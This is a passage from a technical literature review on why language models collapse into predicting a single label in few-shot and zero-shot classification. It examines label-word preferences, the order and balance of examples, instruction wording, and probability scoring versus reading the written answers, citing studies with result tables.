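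| Label words | Llama-3-Instruct | Qwen3.5-Base | LLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | iLLaDA-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| strong / weak | 59% | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% |
| positive / negative | 91% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 50% |
| kind / cruel | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| light / dark | 54% | 51% | 99% | 100% | 49% |
| yes / no | 100% | 100% | 46% | 57% | 48% |
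| safe / unsafe | 10% | 0% | 35% | 30% | 0% |

When the labels were "circle" and "square", models answered "circle" at least 80 percent of the time in 170 of the 172 conditions that had four or more examples. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for all five models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept giving the same answer for 13 of the 18 pairs for which its outputs were readable, and Qwen3.5 did so for 7 of 20. The strongest evidence for the view comes from comparing label pairs within a single model. Given the same reviews in the same order, Llama-3 divided its answers almost evenly between "light" and "dark" but answered "kind" 99 percent of the time when the labels were "kind" and "cruel".

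### Whether the lean comes before the examples

If a model prefers a label word itself, it should favor that word even when the prompt has no examples. Guo and Yuan tested this by giving each model an input followed only by "Answer:" and comparing the log-odds of the two label words. In 45 combinations of a model and a word pair, the model got stuck on one word once the prompt included examples. The word it favored without examples was the one it later got stuck on in 33 of the 45 combinations (73 percent), and in 24 of the 29 with an average log-odds lean larger than 1. The result was similar when the prompt was only "Answer:", with a match in 28 out of 37.

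Word frequency was a worse predictor. In 14 cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, and the model kept predicting the more common one in only 7. Guo and Yuan conclude that the preference is internal to the model and does not simply reflect frequency. The GPT-3 results on BoolQ also support this, but 14 cases are too few to settle it. Sampling error alone allows a true rate of roughly 23 to 77 percent, so frequency could still be a fairly good predictor.

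The 73 percent should also be compared with a better baseline than chance. In the full results with eight alternating examples, the model favoured the first word of the pair in 48 of the 52 readable cases of collapse. That word always stood for the favourable or safe texts, and in alternating order it was also the label of the first example. Always guessing the first word would be right in 92 percent of these cases, though they are not quite the same set as the 45 combinations. Models may prefer words like "kind" and "rich", the favourable class, or the label that appeared first. An experimenter could separate these explanations by swapping the two words, so that "cruel" labels the favourable reviews, and checking whether the model still outputs "kind". Guo and Yuan do not report such a test.

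### Detecting the failure from the log-odds

A model's lean toward one label word shows up in the label log-odds, whatever its cause, and Guo and Yuan use this as a diagnostic. They flag a condition if the absolute value of the log-odds, measured by probability scoring, exceeds 3, the point at which one label word is about 20 times as probable as the other. They then compare the flags with the model's written answers, counting a condition as collapsed if either word makes up at least 80 percent of the predicted labels.

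Across 1,502 conditions, 92.5 percent of those flagged had collapsed (the precision), and the flag caught 84.7 percent of all collapses (the recall). Together with the 64 false alarms, these figures imply that roughly 62 percent of all conditions had collapsed. Flagging every condition would therefore have given a precision of about 62 percent, so the diagnostic adds a good deal, though less than 92.5 percent suggests. When Guo and Yuan varied the threshold between 2 and 5 and the definition of collapse, precision ranged from 77 to 99 percent and recall from 52 to 95 percent.

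An evaluator should look at the spread of the log-odds across inputs as well as the average, because the average alone can mislead. If all ten film reviews had log-odds of +1, the average would be well below the threshold, yet every label would be "positive". The diagnostic also cannot show what caused a lean, since a lean that comes from the examples shifts the log-odds in the same way as one that comes from the label word.

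### Where a fixed lean fails to explain the result

For some label pairs, the order of the examples determines which label a model favors. When examples labeled "ancient" and "modern" alternated, three of the five models kept predicting "ancient". When Guo and Yuan grouped the same examples by label, all five kept predicting "modern". LLaDA-Instruct switched from "cat" to "dog" in the same way. A fixed preference for a word cannot produce both results. Order made no difference where the preference was strongest, as with "circle" for every model and "unsafe" for iLLaDA and Qwen3.5.

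In Guo and Yuan's results, adding examples to the prompt reversed iLLaDA's bias. Without examples, the model leaned towards "safe", with an average probability of 0.61. With four or more, it answered "unsafe" to every input in all 51 conditions, whatever order the examples were in. Guo and Yuan take the lack of an order effect as a sign that the bias is independent of how the model processes the examples, but the reversal makes that doubtful.

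A model can also lean towards a label without examples and not predict it constantly once it has them. Without examples, iLLaDA and LLaDA-Base leaned towards "positive" about equally, at 0.70 and 0.77. With examples, iLLaDA classified 87 to 96 percent of the reviews correctly, while LLaDA-Base scored about 51 percent. The lean is a much weaker predictor with four labels than with two. In a follow-up on news topics, the label the model leaned towards matched the one it got stuck on in 144 of 435 cases, or 33 percent, compared with 25 percent by chance.

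Models can also favour a word in one task and avoid it in another. In the table above, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 answered "yes" every time. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, short stories and everyday knowledge, and found a moderate lean towards "No" throughout. When they estimated the lean under one prompt format and used it to correct answers under another, the correction kept at least 80 percent of its benefit in only about 10 percent of attempts. The lean therefore depends on the prompt as well as the word, which fits the earlier observation that removing one space changed which label the models favoured.

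A prompt that explains the task may remove the problem. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify reviews as "POS" or "NEG". The model classified 92.5 percent of the SST-2 reviews correctly with eight examples in the prompt, and 90.4 percent with none. Like the similar result from Pecher and colleagues, this does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the model and the label words also differ slightly from those Guo and Yuan used.

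### Arbitrary label words and small models

With labels such as "circle" and "square", the model has to learn from a handful of examples which word stands for which class, which is a different task from recognising a favourable review. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that the ability to learn unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar" for sentiment, emerges mainly in larger models. If a small model cannot learn the assignment, it has no basis for choosing between the words, so even a slight bias towards one of them determines every answer.

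The results on "circle" and "square" fit this reading quite well. Without examples, the models gave "circle" an average probability of only 0.70 to 0.83. Strong evidence from a review could overcome a preference of that size, so the failure probably has as much to do with missing evidence as with the preference for "circle". The objection does not apply to "positive" and "negative", where four of the five models also kept predicting the same label. Those words already describe the reviews, so a harmful preference for one of them is the more plausible explanation.

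Definitions can make arbitrary labels usable. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied typed decision models. These are small models that choose between options, each with a name and a written definition. On two-option questions, naming the options with random strings such as "xg6a6" worked about as well as naming them 0 and 1. Guo and Yuan gave their models no definitions, so their results for arbitrary words are weak evidence about prompts that explain the labels.

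The evidence is also limited by model size. Guo and Yuan tested only models of up to 9 billion parameters. Bhatt and Ivanova included models of up to 70 billion and usually found that the larger version of each model gave more even answers. Fei and colleagues found domain-label bias in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which suggests that size alone does not remove every bias, but GPT-3 is now old. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026.

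### Choosing the label words

Since label words matter, an evaluator can try different ones before changing anything else. Li and colleagues swapped label words for synonyms on nine datasets for stance classification, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Their prompt named the task and listed the labels but gave no examples, and they changed only the label words. For each of three instruction-tuned models, the best and worst sets of words differed by more than 0.1 in macro F1 on every dataset.

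The most striking case was Flan-T5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a set of political posts. With the labels "support", "deny" and "neither", it tended to answer "support" every time. Its worst macro F1 on these posts was 0.166, well within the range of a constant prediction. It scored 0.467 with the dataset's own labels, "favour", "against" and "neither", and 0.706 with "accept", "reject" and "neutral". This supports the view better than the circles and squares do, because the prompt explained the task, all the labels made sense, and there were no examples that could have caused the result. But the synonyms differ slightly in meaning, so some of the gain may come from better evidence rather than a smaller bias.

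Trying every synonym requires labelled data. Li and colleagues therefore propose LOADS, a method that needs only about 100 unlabelled texts. It works as follows:

1. Collect candidate sets of label words from a dictionary of synonyms and a language model, and discard unsuitable ones by hand.
2. Run the model with each set and record the activity of the neurons in its last layer as it produces the label.
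3. Calculate the kurtosis of that activity, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate, and choose the set with the lowest average.

The method relies on a modest observed correlation. For most combinations of model and stance dataset, lower kurtosis went with higher macro F1, with rank correlations mostly between −0.2 and −0.6, but for a few the relation was absent or reversed. LOADS raised Llama 3's macro F1 from 0.549 to 0.768 on one dataset. On the political posts, it lowered Flan-T5-xl's test-set score from 0.570 with the original labels to 0.495.

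Label length also makes scores unequal. For Llama 3.1 without examples, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting raw label probabilities for length lowered macro F1 from 0.585 to 0.177 on news topics but raised it from 0.368 to 0.576 on DBPedia. Models can also favor one label when the labels are equally long. Guo and Yuan tested "new" and "old", which are single tokens in all five of their models, and four of the models still kept predicting "old".

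Using neutral label names such as A and B to avoid the model's preferences also removes information about the classes. Fei and colleagues compared three pairs of labels for hate speech. Before any correction for bias, GPT-J did better with "X" and "Y", or with "favor" and "against", than with "neutral" and "hate". After the correction, "neutral" and "hate" did best. These two words described the classes most clearly, and they had both the strongest bias and the most useful information.

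The case for neutral names is stronger when a written definition contradicts or goes beyond the usual meaning of a label. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) built customer-service decisions whose rule appeared only in the definitions. Renaming "escalate" and "hold" to A and B raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Azizi and colleagues distinguish this failure from label bias because the model's answer still depends on the input, but follows the option's name over its definition. Neutral names can lower accuracy when there are more than two options. Sun and colleagues replaced the names of three to sixteen options with letters while keeping the definitions the same, and the accuracy of one model fell from 56.4 to 27.8 percent.

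An evaluator also can't assume that label words that worked for one model will work for another. The words that LOADS selected for one model often worked for that model across several stance datasets, but they usually differed from the words it selected for another model. For Llama 3, it selected "endorse" and "deny" on every stance dataset.

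## The view that the examples in the prompt fix the answer

The examples in a model's prompt can also bias it towards one label. The label bias *b* then depends on the examples' labels and their order. In Liu's strong version of this view, the model can answer only with labels that appear in the examples, so it always predicts "positive" if every example is labelled "positive".

### Why random labels do so little harm

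The idea is a response to a puzzling result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The study put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced their correct labels with random ones from the same set. The models' scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 on average in classification tasks. They should have fallen much further if the models relied on the examples to learn which inputs go with which label.

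Using random English words as labels lowered performance by another 5 to 16 points when the models predicted a label from the input. When Min and colleagues instead used the models to find which label made the input most probable, the same change lowered performance by at most 2 points. Apparently a model that has to produce a label benefits from seeing the right label words, and it matters much less whether they are paired with the right inputs.

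Both results would make sense if the examples served as a list of permitted answers, because random labels almost always still include every answer. With two equally likely labels, all 16 examples have the same label in only one of 32,768 prompts on average, so Min and colleagues almost never tested a prompt with a single label. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in four instruction-tuned models. Wrong labels in the examples made the models worse at choosing between the permitted labels, but hardly changed how often they answered with one of them.

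The small effect of wrong labels is less puzzling than it first appears. Several of the models that Min and colleagues tested did no better than random guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. The classification score of GPT-J, one of the better models, dropped by nearly 10 percent when every label was wrong.

### The same examples in a different order

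Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four SST-2 examples, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85 percent accuracy and others about 50 percent. Most of the failing prompts led the model to predict one label much more often than the other, so a prompt that shows both labels equally often can still produce nearly constant predictions. All 24 prompts contained the same two labels, so the list of permitted answers cannot explain the difference in accuracy unless position also has an effect.

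No order of the examples worked for every model. An order that gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7 percent gave the next smaller version 51.6 percent. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little on SST-2, averaging 93.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points on Subj, where the task is to separate subjective from objective sentences.

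Because the failing orders gave such uneven predictions, Lu and colleagues could look for better ones without labelled data. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples, classified these under each order, and calculated the entropy of the predicted labels:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here *p*ᵥ is the share of predictions that are label *v*. Entropy is zero for a constant prediction and highest for an even split. Choosing example orders with high entropy raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2 from 66.8 to 81.8 percent. The method suits tasks with classes of similar size, but could pick the wrong prompts when one class is much more common.

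The order of the examples may matter partly because models continue the sequence of labels. Liu asked models to label short descriptions of animals as "cat" or "dog". When the labels in the examples alternated, starting with "cat" and ending with "dog", Pythia models with at least a billion parameters scored 72 to 81 points lower than when the examples were shuffled. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so the models must have been answering "cat", the next label in the sequence, even though recency bias would have favoured "dog".

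The same habit could explain why some of Guo and Yuan's models switched from "ancient" to "modern" when the examples were grouped by label instead of alternating. An odd number of examples would test this, because continuing the alternating sequence would then produce the other word. Continuing a sequence cannot explain why "circle" was the dominant answer in nearly every order.

The copy rate can also separate the effect of an example's position from a fixed preference for one label. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) defines it as the fraction of predictions that match the label of the last example. If half the prompts end in a "positive" example and half in a "negative" one, a model that always repeats the last label has a copy rate of 100 percent, while a model that always predicts "positive" has a copy rate of 50 percent. With only a single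 prompt that ends in a "positive" example, both models would have a copy rate of 100 percent.

### How uneven the examples must be

If models have majority-label bias, their predictions should shift gradually toward the more common label as the examples become more uneven. The evidence is mixed. *BiasICL* (2025) tested image-reading models on two medical tasks and found that the share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

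In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested versions of Llama-2 and Mistral on 197 two-label tasks with eight examples each. On average, scores and bias barely changed as the split between labels went from four and four to six and two. They became clearly worse only when one label had a single example or none. But these averages combine prompts that favoured each of the two labels. If a model already leans towards one label, extra examples of the other may correct the lean, and such gains could cancel the losses.

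The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured majority-label bias on SST-2 with four examples and found less of it in larger and instruction-tuned models.

Even when the number of examples is fixed, the choice of examples can bring a model close to a constant prediction. Reif and Schwartz gave the base Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight examples for each task. The average F1 was 0.565 with the best set for each task and 0.355 with the worst. They also divided the standard deviation of the class accuracies by the overall accuracy. This ratio is 0 when a model does equally well on every class, and 1 for a constant prediction on two balanced classes. It was 0.38 for the best sets and 1.08 for the worst, so in many of the worst cases the model had probably almost stopped using one of the labels.

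### Eight examples with one label

Liu tested the extreme case. In the main task, a prompt contained eight examples, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The table compares the results with those for balanced examples.

| Model | Dogs labelled correctly after eight "cat" examples | After balanced examples | Spread of the balanced result |
|---|---|---|---|
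| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% | ±35 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% | ±27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% | ±21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% | ±39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% | ±25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% | ±7 |

Three of these models also classified sentiment, temperature and size, and scored below 15 percent on every task when all the examples had the opposite label. Pythia-1B stayed at zero with 16 examples instead of eight. With four possible animals, accuracy fell from 78–92 percent to zero in all three models Liu tested, and the models assigned at least 83 percent of the probability to the label in the examples.

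Qwen3-8B labelled 42 percent of the dogs correctly when the prompt contained seven "cat" examples and one "dog" example, and none when all eight examples were "cat". A single "dog" example raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent when it came last but had no effect when it came first. The 42 percent may therefore be an average over prompts with the "dog" example in late and early positions.

Liu scored only dogs because a model that always answers "cat" gets every cat right, which would hide the failure. This detects a constant "cat", but it makes the other results ambiguous because a model that always answered "dog" would also score 100 percent. The "dog" example at the end may have restored the model's ability to classify or replaced a constant "cat" with a constant "dog". Liu suggests ending prompts with a correct example of a different class as a defence, and an evaluator who tries this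 should measure accuracy on both classes.

The balanced results are also weak. For four of the six models, they are between 51 and 60 percent, with a spread of 25 to 39 points. Sampling noise would produce a spread of only about 16 points, even with ten dogs per run. These models probably labelled most dogs correctly in some runs and very few in others, depending on the order of the examples. The gap between the columns supports Liu's claim that identical labels influence the answer, but it does not show that these four models lost accuracy from a good starting point. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of such a loss.

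A comparison with prompts that contained no examples supports the view better. On those prompts, Liu's Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B models classified 90 to 100 percent of the inputs correctly, so they could do the task and failed because of the eight identical labels.

### Whether the labels form a closed list

To test whether the labels had to be identical, Liu replaced them with nonsense words. When every example had the label "foo", models assigned "foo" more than 92 percent of the probability. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", these five words together received 42 to 67 percent, and "dog" received less than 0.2 percent. Liu concludes that models' predictions come from the words used as labels in the examples, whether or not these make sense.

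The result supports the idea that the models copy labels from the examples. But if the examples acted as a closed list of answers, other words would have received no probability, and they received between a third and more than half of it. The figure for "dog" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have been just as low without the nonsense labels. In Liu's test with four animals, the models gave the correct animal no more than about 0.2 percent of the probability even without examples, although they ranked it first among the four at least 80 percent of the time. Comparing the probabilities of "dog" and "cat" after the nonsense labels would show whether the models could still tell the two animals apart.

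Ordinary words provide a better test of the strict version of this view, that models choose only from the labels in the examples, and the results contradict it. Liu gave models examples labelled "cat", "bird" and "fish", then a description of a dog. Pythia-1B gave "dog" only 3.5 percent of the probability and was right 1 percent of the time. But Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B gave it 35 and 41 percent and were right 44 and 46 percent of the time, even though no example had used that label. Leaving "dog" out still lowered its probability in every model, by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4 compared with balanced examples, so the labels in the examples strongly influence the answer but don't strictly limit it.

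Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, found an even clearer exception. They gave the base models GPT-J and OPT-13B four SST-2 examples that all had the same label. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-J scored 52 to 53 percent, close to what a constant prediction would score. They then selected better examples by running tens of thousands of random prompts and estimating how much each example helped. With four of these, all positive, OPT-13B reached 84.5 percent.

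Half of the test reviews were negative, so to average 84.5 percent, OPT-13B must have labelled at least 69 percent of them correctly, using a word that appeared nowhere in its examples. Even with randomly chosen positive examples it averaged 73.3 percent, which requires labelling at least 47 percent of the negative reviews correctly. The texts of the examples must therefore matter as well as their labels. Showing both labels did not guarantee high accuracy either, since OPT-13B scored exactly 50 percent with the worst of 50 random prompts that did so.

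On some tasks the labels in the examples have too little influence. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) asked models to name the emotions in social media posts, where one post can have several. Even with correctly labelled examples, the models' answers were closer to those they gave after randomly labelled examples than to the human labels. The effect was stronger in larger models. Random labels still show the full range of answers, so this result is compatible with models using the examples as a list of permitted labels, but it is hard to reconcile with models copying each label from the most relevant example.

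### When one answer is a reasonable inference

A constant prediction may be a sensible response to eight identical labels. Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma (2022) described learning from examples as Bayesian inference, in which the model infers the task from the examples and then answers accordingly. If someone draws eight examples at random from a task where cats and dogs are equally common, the chance that all eight are labelled "cat" is 1 in 256. A task whose answer is always "cat" gives eight such labels every time. The labels are therefore 256 times as likely under the second task, and a model should answer "cat" unless it started with odds of more than 256 to 1 against such a task.

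This reading also predicts a sudden change between seven and eight identical labels, because a single "dog" rules out a task whose answer is always "cat". The effect of position is harder to explain, because the order of the examples carries no information if they are independent draws. A "dog" example should then count as much at the beginning as at the end.

Liu's main reply is that the nonsense labels, five unrelated words, fit no coherent task, so a Bayesian model should treat them as uninformative and return to "dog". But a task of naming animals would almost never produce "foo" or "vex", so these labels are strong evidence against that task, and a Bayesian model could reasonably predict another short, meaningless word. The probability assigned to words outside the list might fit this reading, depending on what those words were. Liu also argues from the models' internal activations,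 where the right answer seems to appear before later layers override it. Of the behavioural results, the effect of position is better evidence for copying than the nonsense labels are.

### How a search for similar examples produces one label

Few people would deliberately choose eight examples with the same label, but software can. Many systems search a labelled collection for the texts most similar to each new input and use them as examples. The texts most similar to a favourable review are often favourable too, so all of them may be labelled "positive".

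Models tend to follow the labels of the examples in the prompt, which *Z-ICL* (2022) calls the copying effect. When one example was identical to the input, the model repeated that example's label in most cases, whether it was right or wrong. Long and colleagues used five examples similar to the input, taken either from the correct class or from other classes. Those from the correct class helped Mistral and Llama 2 choose the right label, while those from other classes gave worse results than random examples. But when all the examples had the same label, models gave a valid label less often, the opposite of what simple copying would produce.

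Copying can be useful when the labels are right. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) classified political texts with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Adding the most similar examples to the prompt raised the model's weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on reports of political violence, and from 0.404 to 0.551 on sentences from party platforms. On these two tasks, choosing the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the retrieved examples without changing the texts, the model's predictions moved towards the new labels.

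The quality of the search limits this benefit. In *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), only 30.9 percent of the examples from an ordinary similarity search had the correct label for the input, so a model that copied their labels would often be wrong.

In one-label prompts of this kind, each input gets its own examples, so the repeated label can change from one input to the next and the predictions over a whole test set are not necessarily constant. The risk of a constant prediction is greater when one class dominates the collection, or when every input shares a single prompt with randomly drawn examples. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied tweets labeled with four emotions, and "optimism" made up 8.7 percent of the test data. If the examples come from a collection with the same proportions,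 four random examples will include no "optimism" tweet 69 percent of the time, and twelve will include none 34 percent of the time.

Including every class equally often among the examples raised the F1 for "optimism" from 0.568 to 0.618 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.439 to 0.497 in the instruction-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, even when the examples were in random order. In the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the F1 rose only from 0.619 to 0.628. The models could often recognise optimism without balanced examples, perhaps because the prompts also listed the classes.

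## The view that the instructions or the scoring are at fault

Guo and Yuan's prompts contained examples but no description of the task. Such prompts may cause much of the trouble. The model may be able to classify the inputs but fail because the prompt doesn't specify the task, or appear to fail because the evaluator misreads its answers. In terms of the label log-odds, a vague prompt could leave the evidence *e*(*x*) so weak that a small label bias determines every answer. Poor scoring could produce a constant prediction even when most of the model's written answers are right.

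### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher and colleagues tested the first possibility directly. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on film reviews, news topics and four-option exam questions, using three Llama models in base and instruction-tuned versions. The table shows some of the average accuracies under probability scoring, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts of each type.

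| Model | Task | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | Film reviews | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, base | Exam questions | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Exam questions | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, base | Exam questions | 37.6 ± 12.3 | 41.6 ± 2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, base | Film reviews | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |
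| LLaMA-2-13B, base | News topics | 60.5 ± 7.6 | 49.4 ± 3.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, instruction-tuned | News topics | 61.6 ± 3.8 | 70.4 ± 1.3 |

On the exam questions, instructions raised the accuracy of these models by 4 to 18 points and nearly removed the differences between prompts. Some of the minimal prompts had probably caused constant predictions. Pecher and colleagues report accuracy for two groups of prompts rather than for each prompt. The first group gave the label words more probability than average, and the second gave them less. For the base LLaMA-3.1, minimal prompts in the first group averaged 52.7 percent on the exam questions, while those in the second averaged 22.4 percent, with a deviation of only 0.2 points. Since the overall average was 43.6 percent, the second group must have contained three prompts. Their accuracy is close to the 22.2 percent that the tagged LLaMA-2 scored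 on the same questions under every prompt, so they probably made the model choose the same letter nearly every time.

Exactly three of the ten minimal prompts end right after the answer options, with no cue such as "Answer:" or "I think it is". If these are the three that failed, the missing cue caused most of the prompt sensitivity. The other seven prompts scored within about four points of the average for instruction prompts, so stating the task would have added much less than the table suggests.

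Accuracy was lower with instructions for the base versions of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaMA-2 on film reviews, and for all three base models on news topics. By the same calculation, three of the ten instruction prompts for LLaMA-3.2 on film reviews averaged 62.0 percent, while the other seven averaged 84.3 percent, slightly better than the minimal prompts. All ten name the task and list both labels, so something else in the wording must have mattered.

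The news results differ. With instruction prompts, all six models gave the science and technology class the lowest average probability of the four. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1, it received 3.8 percent, while the others received between 15 and 21 percent. The models may have been biased against this label, or the prompts may have listed "technology" while the scoring looked for a different word.

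Pecher and colleagues argue that minimal prompts give the label words so little probability that the choice between them is close to random. Prompts that gave the label words more probability had higher average accuracy for every model and task, but the correlation between label probability and accuracy varied, from 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1 to 0.53 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.34 for LLaMA-2. Low probabilities also do not make the choice random, since the base LLaMA-3.2 classified 82.6 percent of the film reviews correctly under minimal prompts while giving "positive" and "negative" less than half a percent each.

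The two kinds of prompt also differ in how well the label words fit. After "All in all, the film was", a reviewer would more naturally write "great" than "positive". Some of the gain from instructions may therefore come from putting the label words where they fit better, which would also be expected if models prefer certain words.

### An instruction not to choose

Detailed instructions can also make a model predict the same class for almost every input. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) asked MedGemma-27b, a Google model for medical images and text, to sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. One prompt asked for the three most likely types, ranked, with a probability for each. Another asked for the probabilities of all nine types and ended by forbidding commentary, reasoning and a chosen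 answer. Both prompts described the tissue types in the same words.

The second prompt lowered accuracy by 14.8 points in one collection of about 10,000 images and by 13.4 points in another of about 7,000, counting only images for which both answers were readable. Sinhal and colleagues then removed only the final prohibition and kept the request for nine probabilities. The table compares the three prompts on 1,800 images from the first collection, with 200 of each type.

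| Requested answer | Correct | Share of the most predicted type | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three most likely types | 39% | 26% | 37 tokens |
| Nine probabilities, with the prohibition | 18% | 81% | 86 tokens |
| Nine probabilities, without the prohibition | 38% | 21% | 480 tokens |

When the prompt prohibited reasoning, the model predicted one tissue type four-fifths of the time and never predicted two of the nine. Removing the prohibition recovered about 19 points of accuracy in both collections, while the number of probabilities requested made no clear difference. Once the model was free to reason, it needed a higher limit on answer length, because only about a tenth of its answers were complete enough to score under the original limit. Raising the limit did not improve results when reasoning was prohibited.

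The prohibition has several parts, and Sinhal and colleagues removed them together. They suspect that the ban on reasoning caused the problem, because the model wrote much longer answers without the prohibition. But the request for three types worked just as well, and it also produced short answers with no room for reasoning. In that format, the model starts with the type it considers most likely. When the prohibition is removed, the model can reason before it gives any numbers, but under the prohibition it has to give a probability for the first type on the list before it has reasoned or named a likely type. This could explain all three results, though nobody has tested it. A prompt that allowed reasoning but still forbade the model to choose an answer would help to separate the explanations.

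In a pilot with 100 images, 99 percent of predictions were for one tissue type when the prompt included the prohibition but not the descriptions of the types. Accuracy was 11 percent, the same as guessing. Sinhal and colleagues attribute this to the prohibition, but the missing descriptions probably mattered too. Another prompt without descriptions asked for the three most likely types. It allowed a choice but forbade reasoning, and 78 percent of its predictions were for one type. In the larger test, its accuracy was 21 percent, compared with 39 percent for the version with descriptions.

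The effect also depends strongly on the model. Sinhal and colleagues gave the two original prompts to three other models and counted unreadable answers as errors. These models lost between 2 and 5 points, while MedGemma lost about 21 on the same images. Mistral-Small-3.1, one of the three, was about as accurate as MedGemma with the better prompt, so the difference is not simply due to how hard the task was for each model. Only MedGemma had special medical training, but we cannot tell from one medical model whether that was the reason.

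### Rules for doubtful cases

Telling a model what to answer when it is unsure might also favour one label. Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. They told the models to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" if a comment was ambiguous. People also labelled 500 of the comments. On average, the models missed 79.9 percent of the comments that people had labelled hateful and 75 percent of those labelled sarcastic.

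Pramanik and colleagues call this "instruction-induced label collapse", but they never tested the models without the rules for doubtful cases. Under the same rules, the human annotators marked 46 comments as hateful, Claude marked 26, and the other three models marked between 9 and 11. On sentiment, the annotators labelled 316 of the 500 comments "Neutral", Claude labelled 173, and the other models labelled 446 to 470. The models were also told to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate, an instruction the annotators did not have, and this may have contributed.

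The results on hatefulness are close to those of a constant prediction. If the models had answered "No" to every comment, they would have agreed with people on 90.8 percent of them, and the published counts imply an average agreement of about 91.7 percent. On sarcasm, all four models answered "No" to about 96 percent of the comments they shared, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was −0.001. This means the models agreed with each other no more than chance would produce among annotators who almost always say "No".

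A simple way to test the rules would be to give the same models the same comments with and without the rules. A third version of the test could add "unsure" as a label, so that doubt would no longer count as "No". Pramanik and colleagues suggest adding such a label in future work.

Leaving out an option for doubtful cases can cause problems too. In *FLARE* (Madhavan, Antonie and Scott, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo sorted 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. The prompt offered no label for a text without any manipulation. For a sentence praising innovation in Tennessee, the model answered "None" and "Not Applicable", which may well have been right. The scoring counted these answers as failures because they were not on the list.

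### A constant prediction that only the scoring sees

The tagged LLaMA-2-13B provides the clearest evidence that the scoring is at fault. Under probability scoring, it scored 24.65 percent, probably because it predicted the same topic for every news article. With the same instruction prompts, it scored 75.5 percent when Pecher and colleagues instead searched its written answers for a label.

The label probabilities suggest why. At the scored position, the four topics had average probabilities of 0.385, 0.377, 0.376 and 0.376 percent. The model was almost certainly about to write something else there, such as the opening words of a reply, and named the topic later. A tiny preference for one label word could then decide every comparison. Anyone who used only the probabilities would have concluded that the model could not sort news articles.

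Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make this argument on a larger scale. They tested seven models on several tasks, using 12 prompts per task with different instructions and answer formats. For multiple-choice questions, they compared probability scoring with grading by a second language model, which received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written reply, and judged whether the reply was correct.

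Under probability scoring, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of models also varied much less between prompts, and the average rank correlation among four models with public weights rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Gemma-2's lowest accuracy is about what a model would score by always choosing the same option on four-option questions, so at least one prompt may have led to a constant prediction under probability scoring.

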